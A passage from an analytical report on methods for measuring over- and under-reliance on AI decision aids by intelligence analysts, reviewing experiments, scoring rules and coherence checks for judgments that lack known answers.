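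The correction made little difference for Lehner and colleagues because they measured calibration across all their forecasts. It matters much more for estimates of overreliance, which depend on the small group of cases in which the aid was wrong. An evaluator can estimate the panel's error rate by mixing in cases with known answers, provided the experts don't recognise them. But those cases may be easier than the open ones, which would make the correction too small.

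### When the panel and the aid make the same mistakes

Experts and aids often work from the same reporting, so a forged document or a false assumption can mislead both. In the next table, the panel is still right 85% of the time and the aid 80%, but they are more often wrong on the same judgment. The analysts behave as before.

| Cases in which both are wrong | Aid's accuracy according to the panel | Measured overreliance (true figure 30%) | Measured underreliance (true figure 10%) |
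|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (unrelated errors) | 71% | 55% | 13% |
| 60 | 77% | 53% | 15% |
| 100 | 85% | 50% | 17% |
| 150 | 95% | 30% | 19% |

In the last row, the panel is wrong only when the aid is also wrong. The measured overreliance rate is exactly right, but the panel recognises only 50 of the 200 pieces of wrong advice. It finds only 15 of the 60 cases in which analysts followed wrong advice, and it counts 105 correct rejections as underreliance. The agency would conclude that its aid was 95% accurate and its analysts were too sceptical, and might then encourage them to follow the aid more often.

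Measured overreliance can also be too low if the evidence that misled the panel and the aid also misled the analysts. Suppose the analysts followed the aid in 54 of the 150 cases that fooled the panel and in 6 of the other 50. They still followed 60 of the 200 pieces of wrong advice, so true overreliance is 30%, but the panel's answers give a rate of 6 in 50, or 12%.

Shared errors also make the correction unreliable. With 100 shared errors, it estimates that analysts followed minus 60 pieces of wrong advice, which is impossible, so the evaluator can see that something is wrong. With 60 shared errors, it gives an overreliance of 7.5%, which looks plausible but is only a quarter of the true figure.

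When the panel must decide what happened, the evaluator can make shared errors rarer by giving the panel later reporting or sources that the aid never had. That isn't an option when the panel must decide what the evidence warranted, because the experts should see the same evidence as the analyst. Experts from another agency may still question assumptions that the analyst's colleagues take for granted.

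### Is the panel answering the analyst's question?

Even a panel that is never wrong can mislead an evaluator if it answers a different question from the analyst's. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) makes this argument about aids used in courts and child welfare. These aids predict an outcome found in official records, such as whether police will re-arrest a defendant. Judges care about the broader risk to society and how far the defendant is to blame. Aids often rate young defendants as high-risk because youth is associated with re-arrest, but judges sometimes override the rating because they see youth as a mitigating factor. If police later re-arrest the defendant, the usual scoring counts the override as underreliance, even though the judge may not have doubted the prediction.

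A tool for screening reports of child abuse in Allegheny County has a similar problem. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, but social workers have said they override it partly because they are concerned with whether the child is safe now. According to Guerdan and colleagues, an organisation that mistakes such disagreements for underreliance may press its staff to follow a tool built to predict the wrong outcome.

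An intelligence aid might give a 10% chance that troops will cross a border within 30 days and advise "no attack". The analyst may accept that estimate but still report a serious threat, because the troops now have the supplies to attack at short notice. If no attack occurs and the panel decides only whether one did, the analyst will seem to have relied too little on the aid, but a panel that decides whether the threat was serious may agree with the analyst. Experts can judge how serious the threat was, which a record of events can't show, though they will probably disagree about that more often than about whether an attack took place.

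Guerdan and colleagues support their argument with examples and do not measure how many overrides have this cause. The argument could also excuse almost any override after the fact. An evaluator can prevent this by asking analysts, when they reject advice, whether they think the aid's estimate is wrong or are answering a different question. Only the first kind of rejection should count towards underreliance. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Coston and Holstein (2023) identify five sources of bias in labels that stand in for what decision-makers care about. They found that only a small fraction of experiments on human-AI decisions examine factors related to these sources.

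## Does reliance follow the aid's accuracy when experimenters vary it?

Experimenters can vary the aid's accuracy and check whether reliance changes with it, which spares them from deciding who was right in each case. In most of these experiments, people relied more on the more accurate aid if they knew how accurate each one was. If nobody told them and they never saw the right answers, they relied on both about equally.

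In the basic design, the experimenter randomly assigns analysts to aids of different accuracy. As usual, each analyst makes a first judgment, sees the aid's advice and makes a final judgment. The experimenter then calculates the switch fraction for each aid and divides the rise in the switch fraction by the rise in accuracy to get the slope. If analysts switch to the aid's answer in 30% of disagreements when the aid is 60% accurate, and in 60% of disagreements when it is 90% accurate, the slope is 30/30, or 1.

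Experimenters still need known answers to establish that an aid is right 60% of the time. They can set its accuracy by selecting cases on which a real aid was right or wrong, by writing the advice themselves, as in an invented scenario, or by having a language model argue for a chosen answer. They can then calculate the slope of reliance against accuracy by counting disagreements and switches, without scoring the final judgments.

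An agency could therefore measure the accuracy of two versions of an aid on solved cases and compare the switch fractions on judgments that never resolve. But the difference in accuracy may not carry over to those judgments. If the versions are right 60% and 90% of the time on solved cases but 60% and 62% on unresolved ones, analysts who rely on both equally are behaving sensibly, even though their similar switch fractions look like a failure to respond to accuracy.

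### What people know about the aid

An experimenter can state the aid's accuracy, which tests whether people use a figure they are given, or reveal the right answer after each case, which tests whether they learn from experience. If the experimenter does neither, people can judge the aid only by their own knowledge and the advice itself.

Analysts who seldom learn outcomes are usually in that last position. Their agency could help by testing the aid on cases with known answers and telling them how accurate it was, but the agency can't give them regular feedback on judgments whose answers remain unknown.

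Analysts without feedback can still get a clue to the aid's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. If an analyst is right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and the aid's errors are unrelated to the analyst's, a 90% accurate aid agrees with the analyst in 66% of cases and a 60% accurate aid in 54%, which is a small difference to notice. An analyst who is guessing gets no clue, because any aid will agree with random guesses half the time.

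### How steep should the slope be?

The right amount of reliance depends on how often the aid is right when it disagrees with the analyst. If *h* is the analyst's accuracy, *a* is the aid's, and their errors are unrelated, then on yes/no questions:

Share of disagreements in which the aid is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If an analyst is right 70% of the time and an aid is right 75% of the time, the aid alone is right in 22.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.3) and the analyst alone is right in 17.5% (0.7 × 0.25). The aid is therefore right in 56% of their disagreements (22.5/40).

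The table compares two ways of using this information. An accuracy-maximiser wants to be right as often as possible and knows nothing about the individual case beyond the two answers. When the answers differ, a probability-matcher follows the aid in the same proportion of cases as the aid is right, but picks those cases at random.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid right in disagreements | Maximiser follows | Maximiser's final accuracy | Matcher follows | Matcher's final accuracy |
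|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | Never | 70% | 39% | 66% |
| 75% | 56% | Always | 75% | 56% | 73% |
| 90% | 79% | Always | 90% | 79% | 86% |

Matching reduces accuracy because a matcher rejects about a fifth of the 90% aid's advice in disagreements, with no reason to think those are the cases where it is wrong. The best policy is to always follow an aid that is more accurate than the analyst and never follow one that is less accurate.

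The maximiser's rule holds even if the analyst and the aid tend to make the same mistakes. In 100 cases, an aid that is 75% accurate is right in five more cases than an analyst who is 70% accurate, so when they disagree, the aid must also be right in five more cases than the analyst. But the matcher's rates change. If both are wrong in 15 cases instead of 7.5, the aid is right in 60% of disagreements instead of 56%.

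### Why a rising slope is not enough

If analysts follow the three aids in 10%, 20% and 30% of disagreements, their reliance rises with the aid's accuracy, but they still reject most of the advice from an aid that is far more accurate than they are. If the rates are 70%, 80% and 90%, reliance rises by the same amount, but they accept most of the advice from an aid that is less accurate than they are. Reliance that stays the same as accuracy rises can also be ideal, since an analyst trying to be right as often as possible would treat the 75% and 90% aids alike.

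People can follow an aid as often as they should but in the wrong cases, as in the first example of 100 cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how an aid presented its advice while keeping its accuracy at 75%. Richer displays made participants follow the aid more often but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Overall, participants overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice.

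Reliance can rise with an aid's accuracy even when people have no idea that the aids differ. Suppose analysts adopt 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice whichever aid they have, because they can sometimes spot a mistake. They will follow the three aids in 46%, 53% and 62% of disagreements because the better aids give more right advice. Spotting mistakes is a useful skill, but this rise doesn't show that analysts know the aids' records.

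An experimenter can isolate the effect of knowing the aid's accuracy by putting the same few cases, with the same advice, into two longer series. The aid is right 60% of the time in one series and 90% in the other, and the experimenter tells participants the true figure. Any difference in how often participants switch to the aid's answer on the shared cases must then come from what they believe about the aid.

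### Feedback makes the difference

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared language models that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The first four conversations established the assistant's record, and the fifth measured how far participants relied on it.

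With feedback, the assistant that had always been right convinced people 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong convinced them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

The difficulty of the questions may partly explain the result without feedback. In a trial run, people answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants could hardly have judged which assistant was better by how often it agreed with them. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people adapted to human advisers without feedback, for example when an adviser was much less accurate than they were. Analysts who know their subject well might therefore do better than these students.

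In 24 of the 40 final conversations analysed for the group with the helpful assistant, the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Participants had just seen it be right four times out of four, so those who believed it had good reason to. Scoring by outcome would still count this as overreliance.

Feedback doesn't guarantee the right level of reliance. In the three studies of *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking*, participants watched advisers predict a stock's performance with accuracy above, at or below chance. Despite repeated feedback, they bet on the predictions more often than the advisers' records justified. The researchers attribute this to people starting out optimistic and giving more weight to results that fit their expectations.

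### Hidden and stated accuracy in lie detection

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of hidden and stated accuracy. Its 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw the guess of an aid based on GPT-4 and could switch to it.

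The researchers built three aids by choosing sets of five transcripts on which the model had been right once, twice or three times. Half of the participants learned their aid's accuracy before deciding whether to switch, but none learned whether a particular guess was right.

| Aid's accuracy | First guesses right | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy stated | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, stated |
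|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the aid's accuracy was hidden, people switched to the aid about equally often whichever one they had. All three groups expected their aid to be right about 60% of the time. Stating the accuracy significantly reduced switching to the two weaker aids but made no significant difference for the 60% aid, which was as accurate as people had expected.

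The switch rates are shares of all decisions, including those where the participant and the aid already agreed. If their errors were unrelated, the two disagreed in about 65% of decisions. The rates with stated accuracy would then correspond to switch fractions of about 21%, 26% and 35%.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure matters less for a good aid, because people benefited from it with or without disclosure. But participants in both groups relied on that aid far too little. They would have maximised their accuracy by following it in every disagreement, which would have made them right 60% of the time rather than 46% to 48%.

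Overconfidence probably explains much of this gap. Participants with the 60% aid were about 60% confident in their first guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were right. Someone who believes they are as accurate as the aid has no reason to switch. If an agency tells analysts only the aid's accuracy, they may therefore rely on it too little, because they also need to know their own accuracy.

The experimenters set the aid's accuracy by choosing which transcripts to include, so the three sets differed in difficulty. First guesses were least accurate on the set where the aid was also least accurate, so a comparison between aids partly reflects the transcripts. The comparison between hidden and stated accuracy is more convincing because both groups read the same transcripts.

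### When a stated figure changes little

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, used an aid that was right 76% of the time throughout. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, give a probability, and revise it after seeing the aid's verdict. Each person judged 160 photographs without learning the right answers during the task. Only about half learned the aid's accuracy.

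The two groups revised their estimates in much the same way. Afterwards, those given the figure thought the aid had been right 68% of the time, and the others thought 67%. The experiment did not vary accuracy, so it can't measure how reliance changes with accuracy, but it shows that a stated figure may have little effect when it is close to what people already assume. That fits the lie-detection results, where the information mattered mainly when it was disappointing.

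Both groups probably relied on the aid too little overall. If any probability above 50% counts as "over 21", their first judgments were right 62% of the time and their final ones 66%. They would have been right 76% of the time if they had always followed the aid.

The average combines participants who adjusted too little with others who adjusted too much. The researchers told one group that the aid labeled as "over 21" about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were not. By Bayes' rule, that label should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 0.83/0.30, or 2.8, if it adds information independent of the viewer's impression. Someone who starts at 45% should then move to about 69%, but participants who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only 8 points. Those who started at 10% or below had an average initial estimate of 2.5%, which should have risen to about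 7% but rose to 32%.

The large revisions may not have been mistakes, since people who estimate 2.5% are often overconfident. Still, an average weight of advice would combine strong reactions from confident participants with weak reactions from uncertain ones, so an evaluator should look at the two groups separately.

Another experiment found a clearer effect of stated accuracy. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Decision Analysis, 2026), Cillo, Sessa and colleagues compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants used all three sources more when told how accurate they were, and used the more accurate sources more often. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but this expectation did not lead them to use those systems' advice more.

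These results support the idea that people respond to a source's accuracy when they know it. But people can use the best source most often and still use it too little. Testing whether they used it enough requires comparing their use with the benchmark, which depends on their own accuracy.

### Describing an aid as competent

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to national security work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with a decision aid, either a human or an AI system, that was described as highly competent or less competent. The researchers expected participants to rely more on an aid if they believed it had undergone more testing and training.

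The description of the aid's competence affected people's decisions, but this treatment varied the aid's reputation rather than how often it was right. A verbal description also gives no percentage from which to calculate how often people should follow the aid.

Reactions also depended on what people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it, those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. An average slope for all participants would mix these groups.

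As far as the published descriptions show, none of the experiments in this section tested intelligence analysts. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a suitable substitute for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the United States Military Academy were less prone than the general public to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. They also had better-calibrated views of AI. Analysts might differ from the public in a similar way, but their training and work are different from those of military personnel.

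### A bad assistant that still helped

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested good and bad advice on live forecasting questions in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023, they asked 991 people for six numerical forecasts for the end of the year, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean. Two groups could consult GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers instructed one version to follow the habits of excellent forecasters and the other to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

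Compared with the control group, the good assistant reduced forecasting error by 24% and the deliberately noisy one reduced it by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly influenced the result. In an unplanned analysis that excluded this question, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the noisy one, a significant difference.

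The experiment measured final accuracy but did not collect a forecast before the advice, so it can't show that people recognised the noisy assistant's bad advice and took only what was useful. Participants may have ignored the assistant's numbers and used its general information, or followed numbers that happened to be better than their own.

The assistants' accuracy was also uncertain. When the researchers asked each one directly for a forecast, the good assistant came closer to the correct answer than the noisy one on all six questions. On the number of commercial flights, the good assistant missed by 4% and the noisy one by 46%. Yet people with the noisy assistant had much smaller errors on that question (0.03 against 0.15 on the study's standardised scale). Each participant had a separate conversation, and the model's answers could vary, so the direct forecasts may not represent the advice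 that people received. The instructions set the assistants' style of reasoning but did not fix an accuracy rate from which to calculate a slope.

### What the design costs

As in tests with invented scenarios, the aids often make far more mistakes than an agency would accept. An aid that is always wrong on two-choice questions is also an odd test, because anyone who noticed could get every answer right by choosing the opposite. A large difference in reliance between a perfect aid and a useless one does not show that analysts would notice their aid's accuracy falling from 90% to 80%. Even with feedback on 20 cases, an 80% aid has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least 18 right, the average for a 90% aid. Analysts who rarely see outcomes are very unlikely to detect such a change unless they are told the aid's accuracy.

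Artificial errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Jones and colleagues note that their assistants had difficulty defending some wrong answers coherently, but a real aid that has misread a report may give a coherent explanation. Using a real model's mistakes, as in the lie-detection study, avoids this problem, even if researchers choose cases in a way that makes those mistakes unusually common.

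Changing an aid's quality can also change how carefully people use it. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the weaker system, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and critical.

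The benchmark assumes that the analyst is right 70% of the time whichever aid they have. If analysts whose aid is 90% accurate put less effort into their first judgments and are right only 60% of the time, the aid is right in 86% of disagreements instead of 79%. Their heavier reliance then looks more justified because their first judgments have become less accurate. Experimenters should therefore compare the accuracy of first judgments across the groups before interpreting the slope.

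An aid's average accuracy can hide large differences between topics. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of questions about elections and 60% of questions about weapons programmes, with equal numbers of each, so its average is 75%. An analyst who is right 70% of the time on both topics would be more accurate always following the aid than ignoring it, but following it only on elections would raise final accuracy from 75% to 80%.

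That analyst adopts the aid's answer in about 43% of all disagreements. An evaluator who used the average would expect 100%, and so would diagnose underreliance in someone who was using the aid as well as possible. The experimenter can avoid this error by varying the aid's accuracy separately for each topic and calculating a slope for each. That requires more cases with known answers, and topics such as hidden weapons programmes have the fewest.

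## What can be measured when no answer is available at all?

An analyst who gives a government a 30% chance of falling by the end of June and a 25% chance of falling by the end of December has made a mistake, because a government that falls by June has also fallen by December. An evaluator can see this without knowing whether the government will fall. Evaluators can also compare analysts with one another without knowing the answer, or give them contradictory advice so that some of it must be wrong.

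### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of competing explanations must add up to 100% if exactly one of them is true. Suppose one of four groups carried out an attack, and an analyst gives them probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. The total is 120%. The smallest correction takes 5 points off each estimate, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The distance between the two sets measures how incoherent the first one was:

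Incoherence = √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.10

A coherent set scores 0, and an analyst who gives all four groups 50% scores 0.50.

The correction improves the Brier score very slightly, whichever group was responsible. If it was the third group, the average over the four estimates falls from 0.145 to 0.1425, and if it was the first, the average falls from 0.245 to 0.2425.

To apply this to reliance, the evaluator measures incoherence before and after the advice. Suppose an analyst starts with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the aid's estimates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An analyst who moves halfway on every group ends with 25% for each, which is coherent because the total is still 100%. An analyst who raises the last two groups to the aid's estimates but forgets to lower the first two ends with a total of 140%. The second analyst has combined the advice badly, regardless of whether the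 analyst or the aid was right.

But an analyst who copies a coherent aid always scores 0, even when the aid is wrong. If analysts are incoherent on their own, blind copying will look like an improvement.

In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami examined how coherence relates to accuracy in the trial of 50 British analysts that Dhami and colleagues later summarised. The analysts estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes in an invented region. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives correct probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% if the characteristics are treated as independent.

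The analysts' four probability estimates added up to 154% on average. The average was 177% among those using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When the same people estimated only the probabilities that the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their totals were close to 100%. An evaluator who asks about two broad possibilities may therefore miss incoherence that appears when there are four.

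The researchers corrected the estimates so that they added up to 100%, and did the same with random numbers. The last two rows of the table follow from the figures in the task:

| Estimates | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Analysts' original estimates | 23 |
| Analysts' estimates after correction | 15 |
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Random numbers after correction | 21 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
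| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |

The correction reduced the analysts' error by 35%, but it reduced the error of random numbers by about as much. Someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 25% four times would have been perfectly coherent and more accurate than the average analyst was after correction.

More coherent analysts did not provide better corrected estimates either. Giving them extra weight in a group average produced a slightly worse result than equal weights. An earlier experiment with general knowledge questions had found the opposite, perhaps because coherent people there also knew more facts, whereas the tribe task supplied all the facts. Real intelligence questions also depend on outside knowledge, so coherence might be more informative there, but this trial can't confirm it.

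Coherent beliefs can also be badly wrong. An analyst who answered 46%, 31%, 8% and 15% would have been perfectly coherent but off by an average of 27 points, worse than the uncorrected average. Coherence checks are good at finding a certain kind of mistake, but passing them is little evidence that an analyst relied on the aid appropriately.

### Predicting another team's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward careful forecasts on questions that will never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. It works as follows:

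1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that have no contact.
2. Members of each team share evidence and discuss the question among themselves.
3. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser scores each person by the squared distance between that prediction and the other team's actual median, with a smaller distance earning a larger prize.

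If members of the other team are trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess about their forecast is the forecaster's own best guess about the truth. In the method's mathematical model, each forecaster receives an independent signal that is right on average and becomes more precise with more effort.

Forecasters can also match one another without doing any work. If a question asks how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, everyone could enter 0 and collect the full prize. Karger and colleagues show that this outcome is not stable if everyone knows that at least one participant will always work hard, the prize is worth the effort, and they all expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

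They tested the incentive on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, a second group could win one for matching a panel of highly accurate forecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

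This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring encourages accurate forecasts. But an evaluator of reliance needs evidence that the people with the best reciprocal scores are the most accurate, and comparing the average accuracy of groups with different incentives doesn't provide it.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues take as a sign that the estimates are stable. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they may have agreed partly because they shared sources. Their combined median forecast of deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. The ranking of policies could still be right, but the forecast shows that agreement between separate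 teams doesn't prevent a large error.

To measure reliance, an evaluator could compare an analyst's judgments before and after seeing the aid's advice with the median judgment of a team that had no access to the aid. If the analyst's probability estimate rises from 40% to 70% and the team's median is 45%, the squared distance from the median rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625. The advice has then moved the analyst away from what informed colleagues believe, though not necessarily away from the truth.

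If the other team uses the same aid, the comparison loses its value. Suppose the evidence supports 40%, the aid wrongly estimates 80%, and the other team adopts that figure. An analyst who copies the aid receives a perfect score, while one who stays at 40% receives a penalty of 0.16.

The method also discourages analysts from using secret information. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, show that rewarding agreement produces the answer implied by what participants know in common. An analyst who rejected the aid's answer because of a restricted report would lose points if the other team had not seen that report. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because, if 50 people each have a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%. This works for information anyone could find, such as an obscure newspaper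 article, but adding people does not help when only three are allowed to read a report.

Forecasters also sometimes hold back their real views. In an anonymous survey after the policy study, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the approach be extended to measure how insightful explanations are, which an agency could find useful for aids that write drafts.

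### Using a colleague as an imperfect answer key

A colleague's forecast can also serve as an answer key that is known to contain errors. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, estimate how often such a key is wrong and correct the scores accordingly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each question to at least three people and collect their probabilities.
2. To score one person, pick another at random and convert that person's probability into "yes" or "no" by a weighted draw, so that a 70% forecast becomes "yes" seven times in ten. This is the reference answer.
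3. Use the pattern of answers across many questions to estimate how often reference answers are wrong.
4. Score the person's forecast against the reference answer, with a correction for those errors.

Under the right conditions, an evaluator can estimate error rates without any known answers by measuring how often three people agree. There are three unknowns: how often the truth is "yes", how often a reference answer is "no" when the truth is "yes", and how often it is "yes" when the truth is "no". The evaluator can estimate them from three counts: how often one person answers "yes", how often two people both do, and how often all three do.

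If 30% of the true answers are "yes" and everyone is wrong 20% of the time, these counts will be 38%, 22% and 16%. They would be the same if 70% of the true answers were "yes" and everyone were wrong 80% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common answer, as Liu and colleagues assume.

Let *m* be the chance that the reference answer is "no" when the truth is "yes", and *f* the chance that it is "yes" when the truth is "no". The corrected scores are then:

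Score if the reference is "yes" = [(1 − f) × Brier score for "yes" − m × Brier score for "no"] / (1 − m − f)

Score if the reference is "no" = [(1 − m) × Brier score for "no" − f × Brier score for "yes"] / (1 − m − f)

With both error rates at 20%, a forecast of 0.8, whose Brier score is 0.04 for "yes" and 0.64 for "no", has a corrected score of −0.16 when the reference is "yes" and 0.84 when it is "no". Neither number means much alone, but if the event really happens, the reference is "yes" 80% of the time and the average is right:

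0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04

An evaluator could estimate whether the aid helped by calculating these scores for each analyst's forecasts before and after the advice. This requires many questions, because individual scores vary widely, and vary more as the reference answers get worse. If *m* and *f* add up to 1, the reference answers contain no information and no correction is possible.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts with known outcomes and found that it reflected true accuracy better than other methods designed for cases without known answers. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes its use in a project that predicted whether scientific findings would replicate, and cautions that the team could not claim much about whether it had found the best experts without knowing the true answers.

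The method assumes that the questions are similar enough that people are equally good at all of them and approach them in the same way. Questions about elections and secret weapons programmes probably don't belong in the same set. The method also assumes that, among questions with the same true answer, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's.

Analysts who consult the same aid violate this second assumption. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 questions and three analysts copy it every time. They always agree, so the procedure estimates that their reference answers are never wrong. The aid's 20 mistakes become part of the answer key, and a fourth analyst who got all 100 questions right would be marked wrong on 20. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and explain that if people can coordinate on shared side information, no method can guarantee truthful forecasts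 without ground truth.

Taking reference answers only from people who have not seen the aid removes this source of shared error, but a forged report can still mislead the aid and everyone else. Expert verdicts have the same problem.

### Looking for agreement that the aid doesn't explain

If nobody works without the aid, an evaluator can still use the aid's recorded answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to detect online workers who copy answers from language models. It takes questions to which the model gave the same answer and checks whether two workers' answers match more often on the same question than on different ones.

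Suppose the aid answered "yes" to 100 questions. Two analysts each rejected its answer on 20, and 15 of those rejections were on the same questions, so the analysts agree on 90 questions. The first analyst's answer to one question matches the second's answer to a different question about 68% of the time. The score is 0.90 − 0.68, or 0.22. Two analysts who copied every "yes" would agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and score 0.

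A score above 0 suggests that the analysts contribute information that the aid lacks. But analysts who follow an excellent aid every time score 0, even though following it may be the right choice. The score therefore can't show whether analysts should have relied on the aid less.

The method is also better at detecting copying than ordinary reliance. Zhang and colleagues tested its assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. They concluded that it could feasibly detect people who copy some answers and work honestly on the rest. It might need a substantial number of known answers to detect people who form their own judgment first and then combine it with the model's answer, as an analyst does when weighing an aid's advice.

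Researchers have also turned this kind of scoring on the models themselves. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps another model predict the answers of other participants:

Score = log(probability of the other answer after seeing this one) − log(its probability before)

If seeing the first answer raises the probability of the second from 25% to 50%, the score is log 2. An agency might use this score to compare aids on questions with no known answer. But Spiro found that language models tend to make similar errors, so an aid could score well by helping to predict other models' mistakes.

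### Giving analysts opposite recommendations

An experimenter can be certain that some advice is wrong without knowing which. The following design is a derivation rather than an established test. Take one yes/no question, and randomly tell some analysts that the aid's answer is "yes" and others that it is "no". A third group answers without the aid. Suppose the final judgments are:

| Group | End at "yes" | End at "no" |
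|---|---|---|
| Told that the aid's answer is "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| Told that the aid's answer is "no" | 30% | 70% |
| No aid | 60% | 40% |

If the true answer is "no", the first group received wrong advice and 80% of its members ended at the wrong answer. If the true answer is "yes", the second group received wrong advice and 70% ended at the wrong answer. At least 70% of the wrongly advised analysts therefore ended at the wrong answer, whichever it was. In general, if *p* is the share ending at "yes" after a "yes" and *q* the share ending at "no" after a "no":

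Share of wrongly advised analysts who end at the wrong answer ≥ the smaller of p and q

This figure is not yet the aid's influence, because some analysts would have been wrong anyway. The group without the aid shows how many:

| True answer | Wrong after wrong advice | Wrong without the aid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Yes | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

Wrong advice therefore raised the share of wrong answers by 20 to 30 points. If 80% of the analysts without the aid had answered "yes", the increase would have been 0 or 50 points. The first two groups alone can't distinguish these situations, because they show only that switching the recommendation changed 50% of the answers.

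Asking analysts for a judgment before they see the advice brings the design closer to the usual measures. Suppose each of the advised groups has 100 members, of whom 60 first answer "yes" and 40 "no", and nobody abandons an answer that matches the advice. In the group advised "yes", 20 of the 40 who disagree switch. In the group advised "no", 30 of the 60 who disagree switch. Both switching rates are 50%, so overreliance and RAIR are both 50% whichever answer is true. The analysts therefore show no ability to tell good advice from bad on this question.

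If the two switching rates were 30% and 60%, one would be overreliance and the other RAIR. The evaluator wouldn't know which was which, but would know that overreliance was at least 30%. The group without the aid should also answer twice, because some people change their minds on a second look even without advice.

Chance can affect these results. If 35 of 50 analysts follow a recommendation, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The result for one question is also weak evidence about others, so an experimenter should use many questions and randomise the recommendation separately for each.

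The bound holds only if the question has exactly one true answer, although nobody needs to know it. For example, if the question is whether a president is losing control of the army, there may be no definite answer. He may control some units but not others, and then neither recommendation is clearly wrong. The bound also fails if the recommendations are opposite probabilities, because the event happening doesn't prove that a forecast of 30% was mistaken.

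Even then, analysts who often follow wrong advice may not be showing poor judgment. If they have been told that the aid is usually right, following it may be sensible by Guo and colleagues' standard, because they don't know that the experimenter has made its advice no better than chance. The design measures how strongly a mistaken recommendation would influence analysts. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how skilled they are. The design also requires equally plausible reasons for both recommendations. Otherwise, the difference in analysts' responses may be due to the reasons given.

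In most experiments, the researcher can correct a deception during debriefing by giving participants the right answer, but here nobody knows it. As soon as the last person has finished, the experimenter should tell everyone that the recommendations were assigned at random and were no evidence about the question. Analysts should then see the aid's real answer, if it has one, and have a chance to judge the case again from the original reporting. The experimenter should also explain that the test did not measure the aid's reliability, or analysts may start to distrust it at work.

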